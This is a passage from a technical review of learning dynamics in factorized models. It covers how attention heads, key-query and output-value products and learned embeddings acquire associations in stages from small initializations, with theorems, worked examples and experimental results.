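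Softmax attention can cause the same problem under any loss. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, note that a head ignores a position completely only if the gap between its attention scores is infinite. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) proves a related result for a head whose key and query weights reduce to a diagonal form. On separable classification data, gradient flow never converges to a finite point, though the direction of the weights does converge.

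### The remaining assumptions

The third assumption is that in the fast part of each stage, when a new coordinate starts to grow, small errors in the active weights do not change the stationary point those weights settle at. This could fail if training passed close to a boundary between two solutions, and the theorem gives no way to rule that out in advance for a particular network.

The function h must also have continuous second derivatives. This excludes ReLU but allows smooth substitutes such as GELU, which many transformers use. Only the attention weights may change during training. The two MLP matrices have a nonlinearity between them, so they do not fit the form u ⊙ v. Training them would also change the growth rates during the plateaus in a way the algorithm does not track.

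Finally, the theorem describes a limit. For any given moment in training, it guarantees that a small enough α exists, but it gives no bound on how small α must be. Pesme and Flammarion have no such bound for linear diagonal networks either, and they observed that the match with the limit got worse after each saddle.

### The one-head experiment

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the theorem and its assumptions on a single attention head with diagonal weights. They trained it to reproduce the outputs of a second diagonal head with random weights, using stochastic gradient descent on the squared error. The data were 1,000 random sequences of 10 tokens, with each token a 50-dimensional Gaussian vector.

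They repeated the training for six values of α from 0.1 to 10⁻³². As α shrank, the curves of loss against rescaled time approached a common staircase, with some steps already clear at α = 0.01. The entries of the two products became active at times that grew further apart, and none later disappeared.

To test the second assumption, they picked five random moments in the run with α = 10⁻³². These were probably all on plateaus, because the transitions are so short. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every weight larger than 0.00001 and continued training for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). The weights quickly returned to their earlier path. To test the third assumption, they added noise of 0.01 at moments when a new coordinate had just passed 0.00001, and training still reached the same endpoint.

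The assumptions can therefore all hold together in at least one nonlinear model. But the task suits them unusually well. Using a single head avoids ties between heads, and using squared error with a teacher of the same design guarantees a perfect solution with finite weights. The same paper also measures rank in vision and language transformers without these assumptions. Those measurements test whether rank grows gradually in practice, but not whether the theorem explains that growth.

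### What diagonal matrices leave out

The singular directions of a diagonal matrix are the coordinate axes, so training can change only their strengths. In a full matrix, training also has to find the directions, which can rotate as other associations are stored.

A diagonal matrix cannot store even the three capitals. It maps e(France) = (1, 0, 0) to a multiple of itself, so u(Paris) = (0, 1, 0) scores zero whatever the weights are. A diagonal head would need the network's fixed layers to turn one vector into the other. Its inner width also equals the full width of the running vector, so it can't show how a real head is constrained by its much smaller inner width.

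The diagonal restriction can also change the number of stages. With full matrices, the three cues for Paris form a single mode because they share one answer. Its strength is √(1.0² + 0.8² + 0.5²), or 1.37, so it activates at rescaled time 0.73. The input direction then rotates until the weights on all three cues are right. The full memory learns in one stage and never exceeds rank 1, while the diagonal memory needs three stages and reaches rank 3. This happens even though the data and final predictions are the same, so the theorem's stage count need not hold for full matrices.

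### Later work on the assumptions

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, extended the result of Pesme and Flammarion to products of three or more factors. They describe each wait as a distance divided by the coordinate's growth rate. With two factors, all the distances become equal as α shrinks, but with three or more, they depend on the relative sizes of a coordinate's starting weights. A random start can therefore put a weakly correlated coordinate ahead of a more strongly correlated one, however small α is. The proof still assumes squared error and a unique next coordinate.

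Rotation is harder to include. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) determine when each dormant neuron activates from how well its weights line up with the remaining error, and let those weights change direction until then. They proved that the procedure matches gradient flow for linear diagonal networks as α goes to zero, but a general proof remains open. For linear networks with two full matrices, they replace the neurons with orthogonal directions and conjecture formulas for the time and loss of every stage. The formulas predicted the singular values well in simulations, including when the inputs vary along different directions from the modes. The closed-form solution of Min and Vidal also allows rotation, but only for symmetric targets.

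Yüksel and colleagues trained more realistic one-block transformers, with full matrices and cross-entropy loss, to predict the next token in artificial sequences. Each token depended on three groups of four earlier positions, which differed in influence. The model learned the groups in order of influence. All three heads first attended to the most influential group, then one moved to the second group, and finally each head attended to a different group.

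This first phase resembles the tie between heads in the diagonal model, where one pattern grows in several heads at once. When the three groups had equal influence, the model learned them in two stages instead of three, one group first and then the other two together. If the heads started out identical, the model never learned more than the first pattern.

The proof covers only a simplified regression version of the task with nearly identical heads. The stages also persisted when a single matrix replaced the key and query matrices, so the product of those two matrices cannot be the only cause of stages in attention.

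## Experiments with separate and merged attention matrices

An attention head contains four trained matrices, and a simplified model can merge the key with the query, the output with the value, or both pairs. Yüksel and colleagues merged the key and query and still saw stages because merging one pair leaves other products in place. Three studies show what changes when a particular product is removed or kept.

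| Study | Merged in every version | Merged in one version, separate in another | Product that always remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Output and value | Key and query | Value weight times key-query weights |
| Nichani and colleagues | Both pairs | None | Output-value matrix times attention weights |
| Huang and colleagues | Key and query | Output and value | Output-value matrix times attention weights |

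### Regression from examples in the prompt

In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang and colleagues compared merged and separate key-query weights on a regression task. Each prompt contains N pairs of an input vector x and a number y, followed by a final input whose y the model must predict. Each y is the inner product of its x with a hidden vector w, which is drawn once per prompt from a normal distribution with mean zero.

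In this task, the weights can only learn a procedure for inferring w from the examples, because memorizing the w of one prompt does not help with the next. Although the task does not involve storing facts, the experiment is relevant to associative memories because it changes one factorization and keeps the data the same.

Linear attention reduces the procedure to a single matrix. The head computes β, the average of y times x over the examples, which is close to Λw when there are many of them. Here Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The prediction for the final input x is βᵀMx, where M combines the trained weights of all the heads:

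M = Σ vᵢUᵢ with merged key-query weights

M = Σ vᵢkᵢqᵢᵀ with separate ones

In head i, vᵢ is the only entry of the value matrix that affects the prediction, Uᵢ is the merged key-query matrix, and kᵢ and qᵢ are the key and query vectors of a head with inner width 1. The other relevant weights start at zero and stay there. With many examples, the best M is the inverse of Λ, because βᵀMx then equals wᵀx.

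### One drop with merged weights

With the key and query matrices merged, each head is still a product of two factors, vᵢ and Uᵢ, so the loss has a saddle at zero and a plateau near it. It has no other saddles. Zhang and colleagues showed that the model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with a single output, whose inputs are the products of an entry of β and an entry of x. This network's correlation matrix has only one row and therefore only one mode. In a simulation with four-dimensional inputs and eight heads, the loss had one plateau and one abrupt drop.

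M gains all its directions during that drop. The single mode has the shape of Λ², so M first grows in proportion to Λ² and then adjusts towards the inverse of Λ. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, M is the identity matrix times a logistic curve, so its singular values all rise together. An abrupt drop in the loss is therefore not evidence that rank grows one direction at a time.

### A sequence of drops with separate weights

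Separating the key and query matrices adds a third factor and many more saddles. The gradient vanishes whenever M has its final value along a subset of Λ's eigenvectors and is zero along the rest, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible maps for four-dimensional inputs. From a small initialization, training visits only five of them, adding the eigenvectors in descending order of variance.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this with four heads, 31 examples per prompt and a Λ with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Runs from six random starts all showed four abrupt drops, and the plateaus matched the formula

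L = tr Λ − Σ λᵢ/cᵢ, with cᵢ = 1 + (1 + tr Λ/λᵢ)/N

where tr Λ is the sum of all the eigenvalues λᵢ, and the other sum covers only the eigenvectors learned so far. The table evaluates this formula for the simulation and adds the stable rank of M at each plateau.

| Eigenvectors learned | Loss with 31 examples | Loss in the limit of many examples | Stable rank of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | – |
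| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.0 | 1.57 |

At each plateau the model performs principal component regression: it predicts using only the part of x along the highest-variance directions. Some loss remains at the end because M inverts the average covariance over all prompts, not the covariance of the 31 inputs in the current prompt. The merged model reaches the same final solution.

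The rank of M rises by one in each stage, but its stable rank falls in the last stage. M approximates the inverse of Λ, so directions with little variance need large weights, and the last direction learned has the largest singular value. In the capitals memory, by contrast, every fact had the same final strength, and stable rank rose with each stage after France was learned. In this experiment, a researcher who tracked only stable rank would mistake the last stage for a loss of rank.

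### Why three factors wait longer

Each head supplies one direction, because a small lead at the start lets one head outgrow the rest. During its rise, the head's key and query vectors have the same length as its value weight v, and v obeys

dv/dt = λ²v² − cλ³v⁵

Near zero, only the first term matters, and the wait from a starting size v₀ is about 1/(λ²v₀). For λ = 0.4 and v₀ = 0.01, that is 625 units of time, and halving v₀ doubles it. The merged model has only two factors, so its wait grows logarithmically with 1/v₀, as in linear networks. For the same Λ and starting size, the wait is about 24 units, and halving the starting size adds fewer than 4.

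The 1/λ² in the formula also explains why later plateaus last longer. If both start at the same size, the direction with eigenvalue 0.1 takes 16 times as long to emerge as the one with eigenvalue 0.4.

Larger initial weights shortened the plateaus here too. Zhang and colleagues varied the initial scale from 0.1 down to 0.000001 for the merged model but only from 0.8 to 0.02 for the separate one. At the largest scale in each range, the loss decayed roughly exponentially from the start. Intermediate scales gave a mixture of smooth decay and abrupt drops, which Zhang and colleagues compare to the loss curves of practical language models.

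They then restored the softmax and repeated both simulations. The merged model again had one abrupt drop, and the separate one had several, with much slower training between them. No theorem covers the softmax case. The choice of optimizer also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows mathematically that, in the same linear model, an idealized version of the Muon optimizer trains all the heads at the same time.

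Theorists still merge the key and query matrices for convenience. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) does so in a similar regression task, as does *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), although the latter notes that separate and merged matrices can follow very different paths during training. Merging changes the number of plateaus, though results about the endpoint may still hold.

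### Fewer plateaus in wider heads

Heads in practical transformers are much wider than 1. Zhang and colleagues varied the width in a model with nine heads and eight-dimensional inputs whose eigenvalues were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With width 1, the loss had eight plateaus. With width 2, it had four clear plateaus, when the model had learned 0, 2, 4 and 6 directions. With width 4, it had only two, at 0 and 4 directions.

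All the key-query pairs in a head share one value weight. The first pair has to grow together with that weight, as a product of three small factors. Once the value weight is large, the next pair is a product of only two small factors and grows exponentially, at a rate of about vλ². It therefore emerges after a brief pause or none.

In this model, conspicuous plateaus correspond more to new heads than to new directions within a head. A head of width 128 could gain many directions in quick succession, so its rank could grow gradually while the loss showed a single drop. A language model's heads could therefore gain rank incrementally even if its loss curve had no plateaus.

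### A plateau with both pairs merged

Nichani and colleagues trained a single attention head to recall facts. Each prompt contained a subject and a relation among noise tokens, and the model had to produce the answer. One run used 16 subjects and 4 relations, for a total of 64 facts. Each relation had its own 8 possible answers, for a total of 32. The token vectors were orthonormal, the attention was linear, and every weight started at 0.00001.

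The loss began at ln 32, or 3.47, the loss of a uniform guess among all the answers. It then fell to a plateau at ln 8, or 2.08, and later to zero. On the plateau, the model spread its probability over the answers that fit the relation, regardless of the subject. Nichani and colleagues call this a hallucination stage because such a model names a random capital when asked for the capital of France.

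The output-value matrix is merged here, so the plateau comes from its product with the attention weights, which the model also has to learn. Each token z in the prompt adds k(z)c(z) to the answer scores, where the number k(z) is the attention that z receives and the vector c(z) is the column of the output-value matrix for z. Gradient flow gives

dc(z)/dt = k(z)g(z) and dk(z)/dt = c(z)·g(z)

The vector g(z) has one entry per answer, equal to how often z occurs with that answer in the data minus how often the model would predict that answer in prompts containing z. These equations describe a small factorized memory for each token, with the usual saddle at zero.

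### Why the relation comes first

The length of g(z) sets the growth rate near zero. If the eight answers to each relation are equally common, the length is 0.077 for a relation and 0.029 for a subject. It is zero for a noise token, which carries no information about the answer. Relations grow faster than subjects mainly because each relation appears in a quarter of the prompts, compared with a sixteenth for each subject.

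Exponential growth amplifies this difference. By about time 150, the relation weights have grown 100,000-fold and the subject weights only about 80-fold. The subject weights take until about time 390 to grow 100,000-fold. Learning the relations does not speed up their growth, because the probability the model gives each answer, averaged over the four relations, is still 1/32. These times follow from the growth equations and are rough estimates for the actual run.

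If the attention weights were held fixed, the model would reduce to a merged memory, which has no plateau but would still learn the relation faster than the subject. The plateau therefore comes from training the attention weights, while the data determine the order in which the relation and subject are learned.

This stage raises the rank of the output-value matrix by three. The column for each relation raises the scores of its own eight answers and lowers the other 24 by equal amounts. The four columns have rank 3 because they sum to zero, and they all grow at the same rate, so the three directions appear in the same stage.

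### What the factual-recall theorem requires

Nichani and colleagues proved that such a relation-only phase occurs. For any tolerance, there is an initialization scale α and a time T* such that every weight belonging to a subject or a noise token stays below √α until T*. At some moment before T*, the model's answer probabilities are within that tolerance of the best prediction from the relation alone. They also proved separately that the loss converges to zero.

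Both results assume linear attention, orthonormal token vectors, gradient flow on the two merged matrices and answer sets that do not overlap. They also require an initialization in which every entry of the output-value matrix is α and every attention weight is α√(A + 1), where A is the number of answers. The growth equations conserve k² minus the squared length of c, and this initialization sets the difference to α². The attention weights therefore never reach zero, so training cannot get stuck at the saddle.

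The theorem about the relation-only phase also assumes that all subject-relation pairs are equally frequent and that subjects greatly outnumber relations. With R relations and K answers to each, it requires at least 8R√(2K) subjects. For 4 relations and 8 answers to each, that is 128 subjects, eight times as many as in the run, so the theorem does not cover the run. It also requires 4R√(2K) noise tokens for each position in the prompt, or 64 in this case. These conditions are probably much stricter than necessary, but Nichani and colleagues note that the intermediate stage can look different without many more subjects than relations. The theorem does not give the length of the plateau.

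They also trained a softmax head with fixed random token vectors. It went through a similar phase, when it had learned which answers fit the relation but not which fit the subject. The growth equations above don't apply directly to this head because softmax spreads attention over the whole prompt even when the key-query weights are zero. The output-value matrix can therefore start learning without those weights.

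*Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyzes a model in which the key-query pair and the other weights grow at different times. Starting from size ε, the other weights settle into a rank-1 pattern in a time proportional to ln(1/ε). The key and query matrices stay near their initial size during this time because their gradient has no linear term at the origin. In the linear-attention model, a token's attention weight and its output-value column must instead grow together.

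### Inferring a language that training never supplied

Huang and colleagues kept the key and query matrices merged and compared separate output and value matrices with merged ones. Both versions fitted the training data on the 80 people in 20 cities, but only the version with separate matrices inferred the 60 missing languages. It still did so when they reduced the inner width from 128 to 4.

Under cross-entropy, the weights keep growing after the model gets every training example right, so only their relative sizes can converge. Earlier theorems describe the result as the solution to a margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights for which every right answer scores at least 1 higher than every wrong one.

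"Smallest" means something different in the two versions. For a merged matrix W, the size is its Frobenius norm. For separate matrices, it is half the sum of their squared Frobenius norms. The split of W that minimizes this size gives each factor the square root of every singular value. Each factor's squared norm then equals the sum of the singular values, so the size is the nuclear norm of W.

By symmetry, the part of W that distinguishes the cities consists of 19 copies of the pattern in the table below. There is one fewer copy than there are cities because only differences between scores matter. The table's columns are the residents of a city.

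| | One resident whose language is known | Three residents whose language is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the right city | 1 | 1 |
| Score for the right language | 1 | g |

The training examples force the three scores of 1, but nothing forces g to be positive. The pattern is a 2-by-4 matrix. The sum of its squared entries is 5 + 3g², and the product of its two singular values is √3(1 − g) for g up to 1. Its squared nuclear norm is therefore

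5 + 3g² + 2√3(1 − g)

which is smallest at g = 1/√3, or 0.58.

| g | Squared Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.91 |
| 0.58 | 6 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 |

The merged model therefore leaves g at zero, and all 20 languages tie. Raising g makes the two rows more alike, and up to 0.58 this lowers the nuclear norm even though the entries themselves grow. In general, let m_train people in each city have a known language and m_test have a missing one. Huang and colleagues proved that in the nuclear-norm solution, the right answer to every missing question beats each wrong answer by at least

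min(1, √(m_train/m_test))

If one resident in five has a known language, the bound is 0.5, and if one in a hundred does, it is still about 0.1. The bound depends only on this ratio, not on whether living in a city has any real connection with the second attribute, so the same mathematics produces both useful generalization and false inferences.

### Norm and rank are different here

The nuclear-norm solution does not have the lowest possible rank. If g were 1, the two rows of the pattern would be identical and W would have rank 20, with 19 directions for the cities and one for the difference between city questions and language questions. With g = 0.58, the rows differ and the rank is 39, the same as in the merged solution with g = 0.

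Stable rank is higher for the factorized solution (6.7) than for the merged one (5.75), because factorization adds entries without changing the largest singular value. By this measure, the factorized model would look slightly less low-rank, even though it is the one that generalizes. The clearer difference is in the singular values of each pattern. From the merged to the factorized solution, the smaller value falls from 0.84 to 0.30 and the larger rises from 2.07 to 2.43.

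The theorem for the factorized model guarantees only that the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the margin problem, which need not be the minimum. Huang and colleagues conjecture that training does reach the minimum under mild assumptions. The theorem also assumes a fixed attention pattern and an inner width at least as large as the rank of the solution, so it does not explain the successful run with an inner width of 4.

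*Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) reports a similar advantage for separate key and query matrices. When there were fewer training prompts than the square of the input dimension, the separate version ended with a lower error on new prompts than the merged one. With more data, the two versions reached similar solutions. Their training curves looked alike even when data were scarce, so using separate matrices can change the final solution without producing visible stages during training.

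### The endpoint and the path

The nuclear-norm theorem is about the end of training. It doesn't involve saddles or plateaus, and it doesn't require a small initialization, so the successful inference is not by itself evidence for stage-by-stage learning.

Huang and colleagues proved one result about the whole training path, but only for the merged model. With trainable attention and the same special start as in the factual-recall theorem, the model's loss on the missing languages never falls below ln 20, or about 3.0, which is the loss from guessing uniformly among the languages. The proof uses symmetry. When a person's language is missing, nothing in the data or the start distinguishes one language from another for that person, so the languages' scores remain equal. Huang and colleagues leave the same analysis of the factorized model to future work because its equations contain products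 of more weights.

The starting gradient roughly indicates what the factorized model would learn from a small initialization with fixed, equal attention. For the 100 training examples, it has one singular value of 0.131, nineteen of 0.021 and nineteen of 0.008. The strongest mode distinguishes city questions from language questions. The next 19 link each person to a city and, more weakly, to its language. In these modes, a person whose language is missing from the training examples already scores higher for the right language than for any other. The margin is about 30 per cent of the margin for the right city.

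The inference should therefore appear during the second stage, well before the weights approach their final direction. It should appear for all 20 cities at the same time, since the 19 modes are equally strong. Nobody has proved that this argument holds for the full course of training, but it suggests that early low-rank growth and the final nuclear norm favour the same inferences in this task.

### True and false associations in five language models

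Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five real language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on facts about invented people to look for the same behaviour. Each test paired five facts with five implications, such as five cities with five languages. The models saw a fact about every person but the implication for only one person in five.

One set of pairs matched each city with its real language. Another set shuffled the languages, so Paris might be paired with Japanese. The remaining three sets paired unrelated attributes, such as a country and a programming language. The table gives the average rank of the intended answer among the ten candidates, where 0 is the top position.

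| Model | True city–language | Shuffled city–language | Country–code | Profession–colour | Sport–music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A random order of the ten candidates would give an average rank of 4.5, and a model that had learned only which five were of the right kind would average 2. All five models almost always ranked the true language first. For the invented associations, 17 of the 20 averages are below 2, and half are below 1. The models therefore often extended an arbitrary pattern to new people, but not reliably. Qwen's result on the shuffled languages is no better than chance, and several others are only slightly better than a guess among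 the right five.

The advantage for true pairs probably reflects earlier training. As Huang and colleagues point out, the models already associated Paris with French. But they had to learn the invented links from a handful of people, and in the shuffled case those links contradicted associations they had already learned.

These results fit the theory's prediction that a few examples are enough to spread an association, whether true or false. They do not show that factorization is the cause, because all five models have separate output and value matrices and nobody trained merged versions for comparison. The models also have many layers and MLP blocks that could produce the same inferences, and fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, not from a point near zero.

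## Experiments with learned token embeddings

Most of the models so far keep the token vectors fixed and train the matrices between them. Language models train the token vectors too. Suppose a model scores answer y for input x by the inner product of their embeddings, u(y) and e(x), and training updates both. The table of scores is then a product UE, where the rows of U are the answer embeddings and the columns of E are the input embeddings, so U and E are the two factors of a factorized memory.

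This arrangement makes the exact solution easier to apply. Each input selects its own column of E, so the inputs to the product are one-hot vectors (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere), which are always orthonormal. The modes come directly from the statistics of the text, without the interference that random or correlated token vectors cause.

### Word vectors from co-occurrence counts

Word2vec is an older method that gives each word a vector. It raises the inner product of words that occur near each other in a text and lowers the inner product of random pairs. Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with an approximation that holds for small vectors. If Pᵢⱼ is the frequency of the pair i, j in the text and PᵢPⱼ is the frequency expected by chance, the approximate loss is lowest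 when the inner product equals

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The target is 0 for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that co-occur three times that often, and −2 for words that never co-occur. With suitable weights on the pairs and a single vector per word, training amounts to fitting VᵀV to M under squared error. This is close to the symmetric problem that Min and Vidal solved, although M can have negative eigenvalues, which VᵀV cannot reproduce.

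Word vectors initialized at small values gain one direction at a time, in descending order of the eigenvalues of M, until they fill the available dimensions. Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia and found that the leading directions corresponded to recognizable topics. The approximate loss also gave training curves and final word vectors very similar to those of word2vec. This is good evidence that the predicted order holds for real text, but word2vec has no attention heads or hidden layers, and its loss depends only on pairs of words.

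### From word pairs to next-word prediction

A language model predicts the next word from a whole context. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) simplifies this by giving every distinct context its own freely trainable vector. The result is a factorized memory with one row per word and one column per context. This leaves out a constraint of real transformers, in which the same weights produce the vectors of two similar contexts, so the vectors cannot move independently.

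Their target is the support matrix, which has a 1 wherever a word follows a context in the training data, no matter how often, and a 0 everywhere else. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred support matrix S̃. For example, if Paris and Lyon follow a context but Nairobi does not, the context's column is (1, 1, 0) before centring and (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) after it.

Frequencies can be ignored because of how the scores behave at the end of training. Under cross-entropy with a vanishing penalty on the weights, the scores of words that can follow a context rise without limit above those of words that cannot, while the differences among the possible words stay finite. The growing part of the scores therefore depends only on the support. Earlier work proved that S̃ gives the shape of this part in symmetric cases, and experiments suggest that it approximates the shape well in others.

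To study how training progresses, Zhao and Thrampoulidis switch to squared error with S̃ as the target. The theorem of Gidel and colleagues then applies directly, provided the initial weights are aligned with the modes. As the initial weights approach zero, each mode appears in a sudden step at a rescaled time of 1/σ, where σ is its strength in S̃. In simulations on a small synthetic dataset, random initial factors with the same overall size as aligned ones gave similar curves for the singular values of the score matrix.

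One small dataset, whose S̃ has rank 6, uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest mode separates animals from plants, and the second separates mammals from other animals, much like the earlier canary and salmon example. A two-layer transformer with vectors of width 128 also learned the broad categories first. It distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned narrower properties, such as living in water, between epochs 40 and 200. This network has attention and MLP blocks, so the result supports the order of learning outside the simplified model. The comparison uses predictions at four checkpoints, so it doesn't show separate rank-one steps.

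The modes of larger datasets are harder to interpret. For 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, single modes mostly had no clear meaning, but combinations of modes did. For example, words with positive entries in both of the first two modes were verbs, and the third mode split them into past and present tense. A stage that adds one direction to the memory therefore does not necessarily add a single fact or concept that a person would recognize.

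### Changing the order with weights

Because the theory ties the order of learning to the mode strengths, changing those strengths should change the order. Zhao and Thrampoulidis examine a case with two common answers and two rare ones. Each common answer is correct in R contexts and each rare answer in only one. For R = 10, the memory has three modes:

| What the mode separates | Strength in S̃ | Rescaled time of the step |
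|---|---|---|
| The two common answers | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Common answers from rare ones | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| The two rare answers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A three-layer convolutional network learned to classify handwritten digits in roughly this sequence. Its training set had 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. At step 13 it recognized the common digits but misclassified the rare ones. By step 55 its only errors were confusing the two rare digits with each other, and by step 60 it made no errors.

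They then divided the squared error on every common context by R, so that each answer had the same total weight in the loss. In their analysis, all three modes now have strength 1, and the memory learns them at the same time. In the paper's simulations, the plateaus between the modes disappear, as the analysis predicts.

However, the calculation depends on which matrix is trained. Let Ω be the diagonal matrix that multiplies each common context's error by 1/√R before squaring, and let H be the matrix of context vectors. The strengths are equal if gradient flow updates HΩ. If it updates H instead, the weights in Ω enter the early growth equations twice, through S̃Ω². The three growth rates then become 0.32, 0.74 and 1.00, so the memory separates the rare answers first.

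The reason is the square-root rule for shared answers. Ten contexts that share an answer, each with a tenth of the weight, together form a weaker mode than one context with full weight. Dividing the squared error on common contexts by √R, or about 3.2, and not by 10, would give all three modes the same initial growth rate when training H directly. Balancing the total weight of each answer in the loss therefore does not balance the speed at which a factorized memory learns the answers.

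### What cross-entropy changes

Under squared error, the singular values of the score matrix rise and then level off. In the corresponding cross-entropy simulation, they kept growing without limit but stayed in the same order, and those that ended up largest began to rise first. No theorem covers this case. Zhao and Thrampoulidis point out that cross-entropy couples the singular directions, so the separate logistic equations no longer apply. They justify using squared error as an approximation to cross-entropy when the scores are near zero.

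The support governs the end of training, but the starting gradient of cross-entropy also depends on how often each context and next word occur. Suppose Paris follows the context above nine times in ten, Lyon once in ten and Nairobi never. All three words begin with probability 1/3, so the starting gradient for this context is proportional to (0.57, −0.23, −0.33). Lyon's score initially falls, although the support matrix gives Lyon the same target as Paris. Contexts that occur more often also have larger gradients, whereas S̃ gives every context equal weight.

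When frequencies are uneven, the modes that grow first can therefore differ from the modes of S̃, even if the final scores approach the pattern of S̃. If the two matrices have similar modes on a dataset, cross-entropy simulations on that dataset cannot distinguish the explanations. A corpus with frequent and rare continuations that share the same support would test them better.

The theory also assumes that the embedding width is at least the number of words in the vocabulary, but language models usually have far narrower embeddings. In a preliminary test with a width of 3, squared error and synthetic data, the memory retained the three strongest modes, as the theory of narrow memories predicts for one-hot inputs. Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave to future work a proper analysis of narrow embeddings and of how transformer layers restrict the context vectors.

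### Which statistics reach an embedding first

Two other papers follow the vectors of individual tokens and ask which statistics of the data they reflect. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, start with a linear model that adds up the vectors of all the tokens in a sequence and compares the sum with each answer vector. The early growth of a token's vector e(x) is roughly

de(x)/dt ∝ Uᵀ(label distribution of x − (1/V) UE · co-occurrence of x)

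Here V is the vocabulary size. The label distribution gives the frequency of each answer in sequences that contain x, and the co-occurrence vector gives the chance that each other token also appears in them. The first term contains one small matrix, U, while the second contains three because it describes how the embeddings of the other tokens already affect the model's predictions. The label distribution should therefore shape the embedding of x first when training starts from small weights.

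The experiments used three versions of an addition task. Every sequence contains two "anchor" numbers from 11 to 20 and a third number, and the answer depends on their sum. In ordinary and modular addition, the third number lies between 101 and 140. In the remaining version, the third number's range shifts with the anchors so that the answers always lie between 101 and 140.

| Task | What differs between anchors | Linear model | Network with ReLU |
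|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | Label distribution | Orders the anchor vectors quickly | Orders them quickly |
| Addition with the same range of answers for every anchor pair | Co-occurrence | Orders them more slowly | Orders them more slowly |
| Modular addition | Only the joint statistics of answer and other tokens | Points them all in nearly the same direction | Orders them after more training |

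In the second task, an anchor's label distribution does not depend on its value. However, larger anchors occur with smaller numbers, so once the model has learned to use those numbers, its predictions from them have a bias that depends on the anchor. Training then adjusts the anchor vectors to correct this bias. The delay occurs because the model must learn to use the numbers before it can learn this correction, and it would not appear in a memory whose inputs occur one at a time.

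The theory depends on the starting scale, which is ambiguous in these experiments. Yao and Xu call it small and draw the weights from N(0, d^(−0.8)), with a width d of 200. If the second parameter is a variance, as is usual, the typical weight is 0.12, which is larger than the common choice of 1/√d, or 0.07. If it is a standard deviation, the typical weight is 0.014. The language models below use the same notation, so their starting weights could be either ordinary in size or very small. The order of events agrees with the growth equation, but the experiments do not vary the starting scale, so they do not show that a small scale causes this order.

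Yao and Xu trained 12-layer language models with the Qwen2.5 architecture, one on each of five parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts. Token pairs with similar next-token distributions tended to have similar embeddings, most clearly among the most similar pairs. In the mathematics data, for example, the tokens "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" usually precede a multiplication sign or a closing bracket, and their vectors were nearly parallel. The token "/e" never occurs there, and its vector was different. Models with the Llama 2 architecture gave similar results. These comparisons used embeddings from the end of training, so they show that the embeddings reflect next-token distributions but not when they began to do so.

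### From single tokens to combinations

*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) extends the analysis to statistics that involve several tokens. Order 0 is the distribution of answers given one token, and each higher order adds one more token from the context. Each order is a table of statistics with many modes of its own, so a step from one order to the next is different from a step in rank.

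The role of a small start is easiest to see in a network with two input tokens and the activation z + z², applied to the sum of their vectors. The label-driven part of the gradient for the first token's vector is the average, over the data, of

u(y) ⊙ (1 + 2e(x₁) + 2e(x₂))

where ⊙ is again the entry-by-entry product. The 1 contributes a term that depends only on how often x₁ occurs with each answer, which is order 0. The last term depends on the joint frequency of y, x₁ and x₂, which is order 1, and it contains an additional small embedding.

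In general, each additional context token multiplies the contribution by another small factor. Yao and colleagues proved that if the typical starting weight is d^(−γ), with γ above one half, the order-m contribution is about d^(−mγ) times the order-0 contribution. With d = 128 and γ = 0.75, the ratio is 0.026 for order 1 and 0.0007 for order 2, ignoring constants.

This suppression weakens as the embeddings grow. A second result describes a late phase in which the embeddings are large and a high-degree polynomial approximates the activation. All the orders then contribute on the same scale, and the highest order has the largest effect. The theory therefore predicts one clear phase of order-0 learning, but not a separate plateau for every later order.

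An experiment with three input tokens fits that reading. The answer was the sum of two anchors and a third number, modulo the number of possible answers, so order 0 could not distinguish the anchors. Their vectors formed a compact cluster at epoch 10, a smooth curve at epoch 100 and a more complex shape at epoch 1,000. Despite the paper's title, orders 1 and 2 entered together. The similarities between the vectors soon matched both, and order 2 matched better later on.

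### A pause caused by uninformative statistics

The link between these orders and a delay in learning is clearest in modular addition. In one experiment, the inputs were two numbers from 1 to 20 and the answer was their sum modulo M. When M divides 20, every number has exactly the same distribution of answers. For M = 4, 5, 10 and 20, the networks needed thousands of epochs to reach 95 per cent training accuracy. For the other values tested, the distributions differ slightly between numbers, and the networks typically needed only a few hundred epochs.

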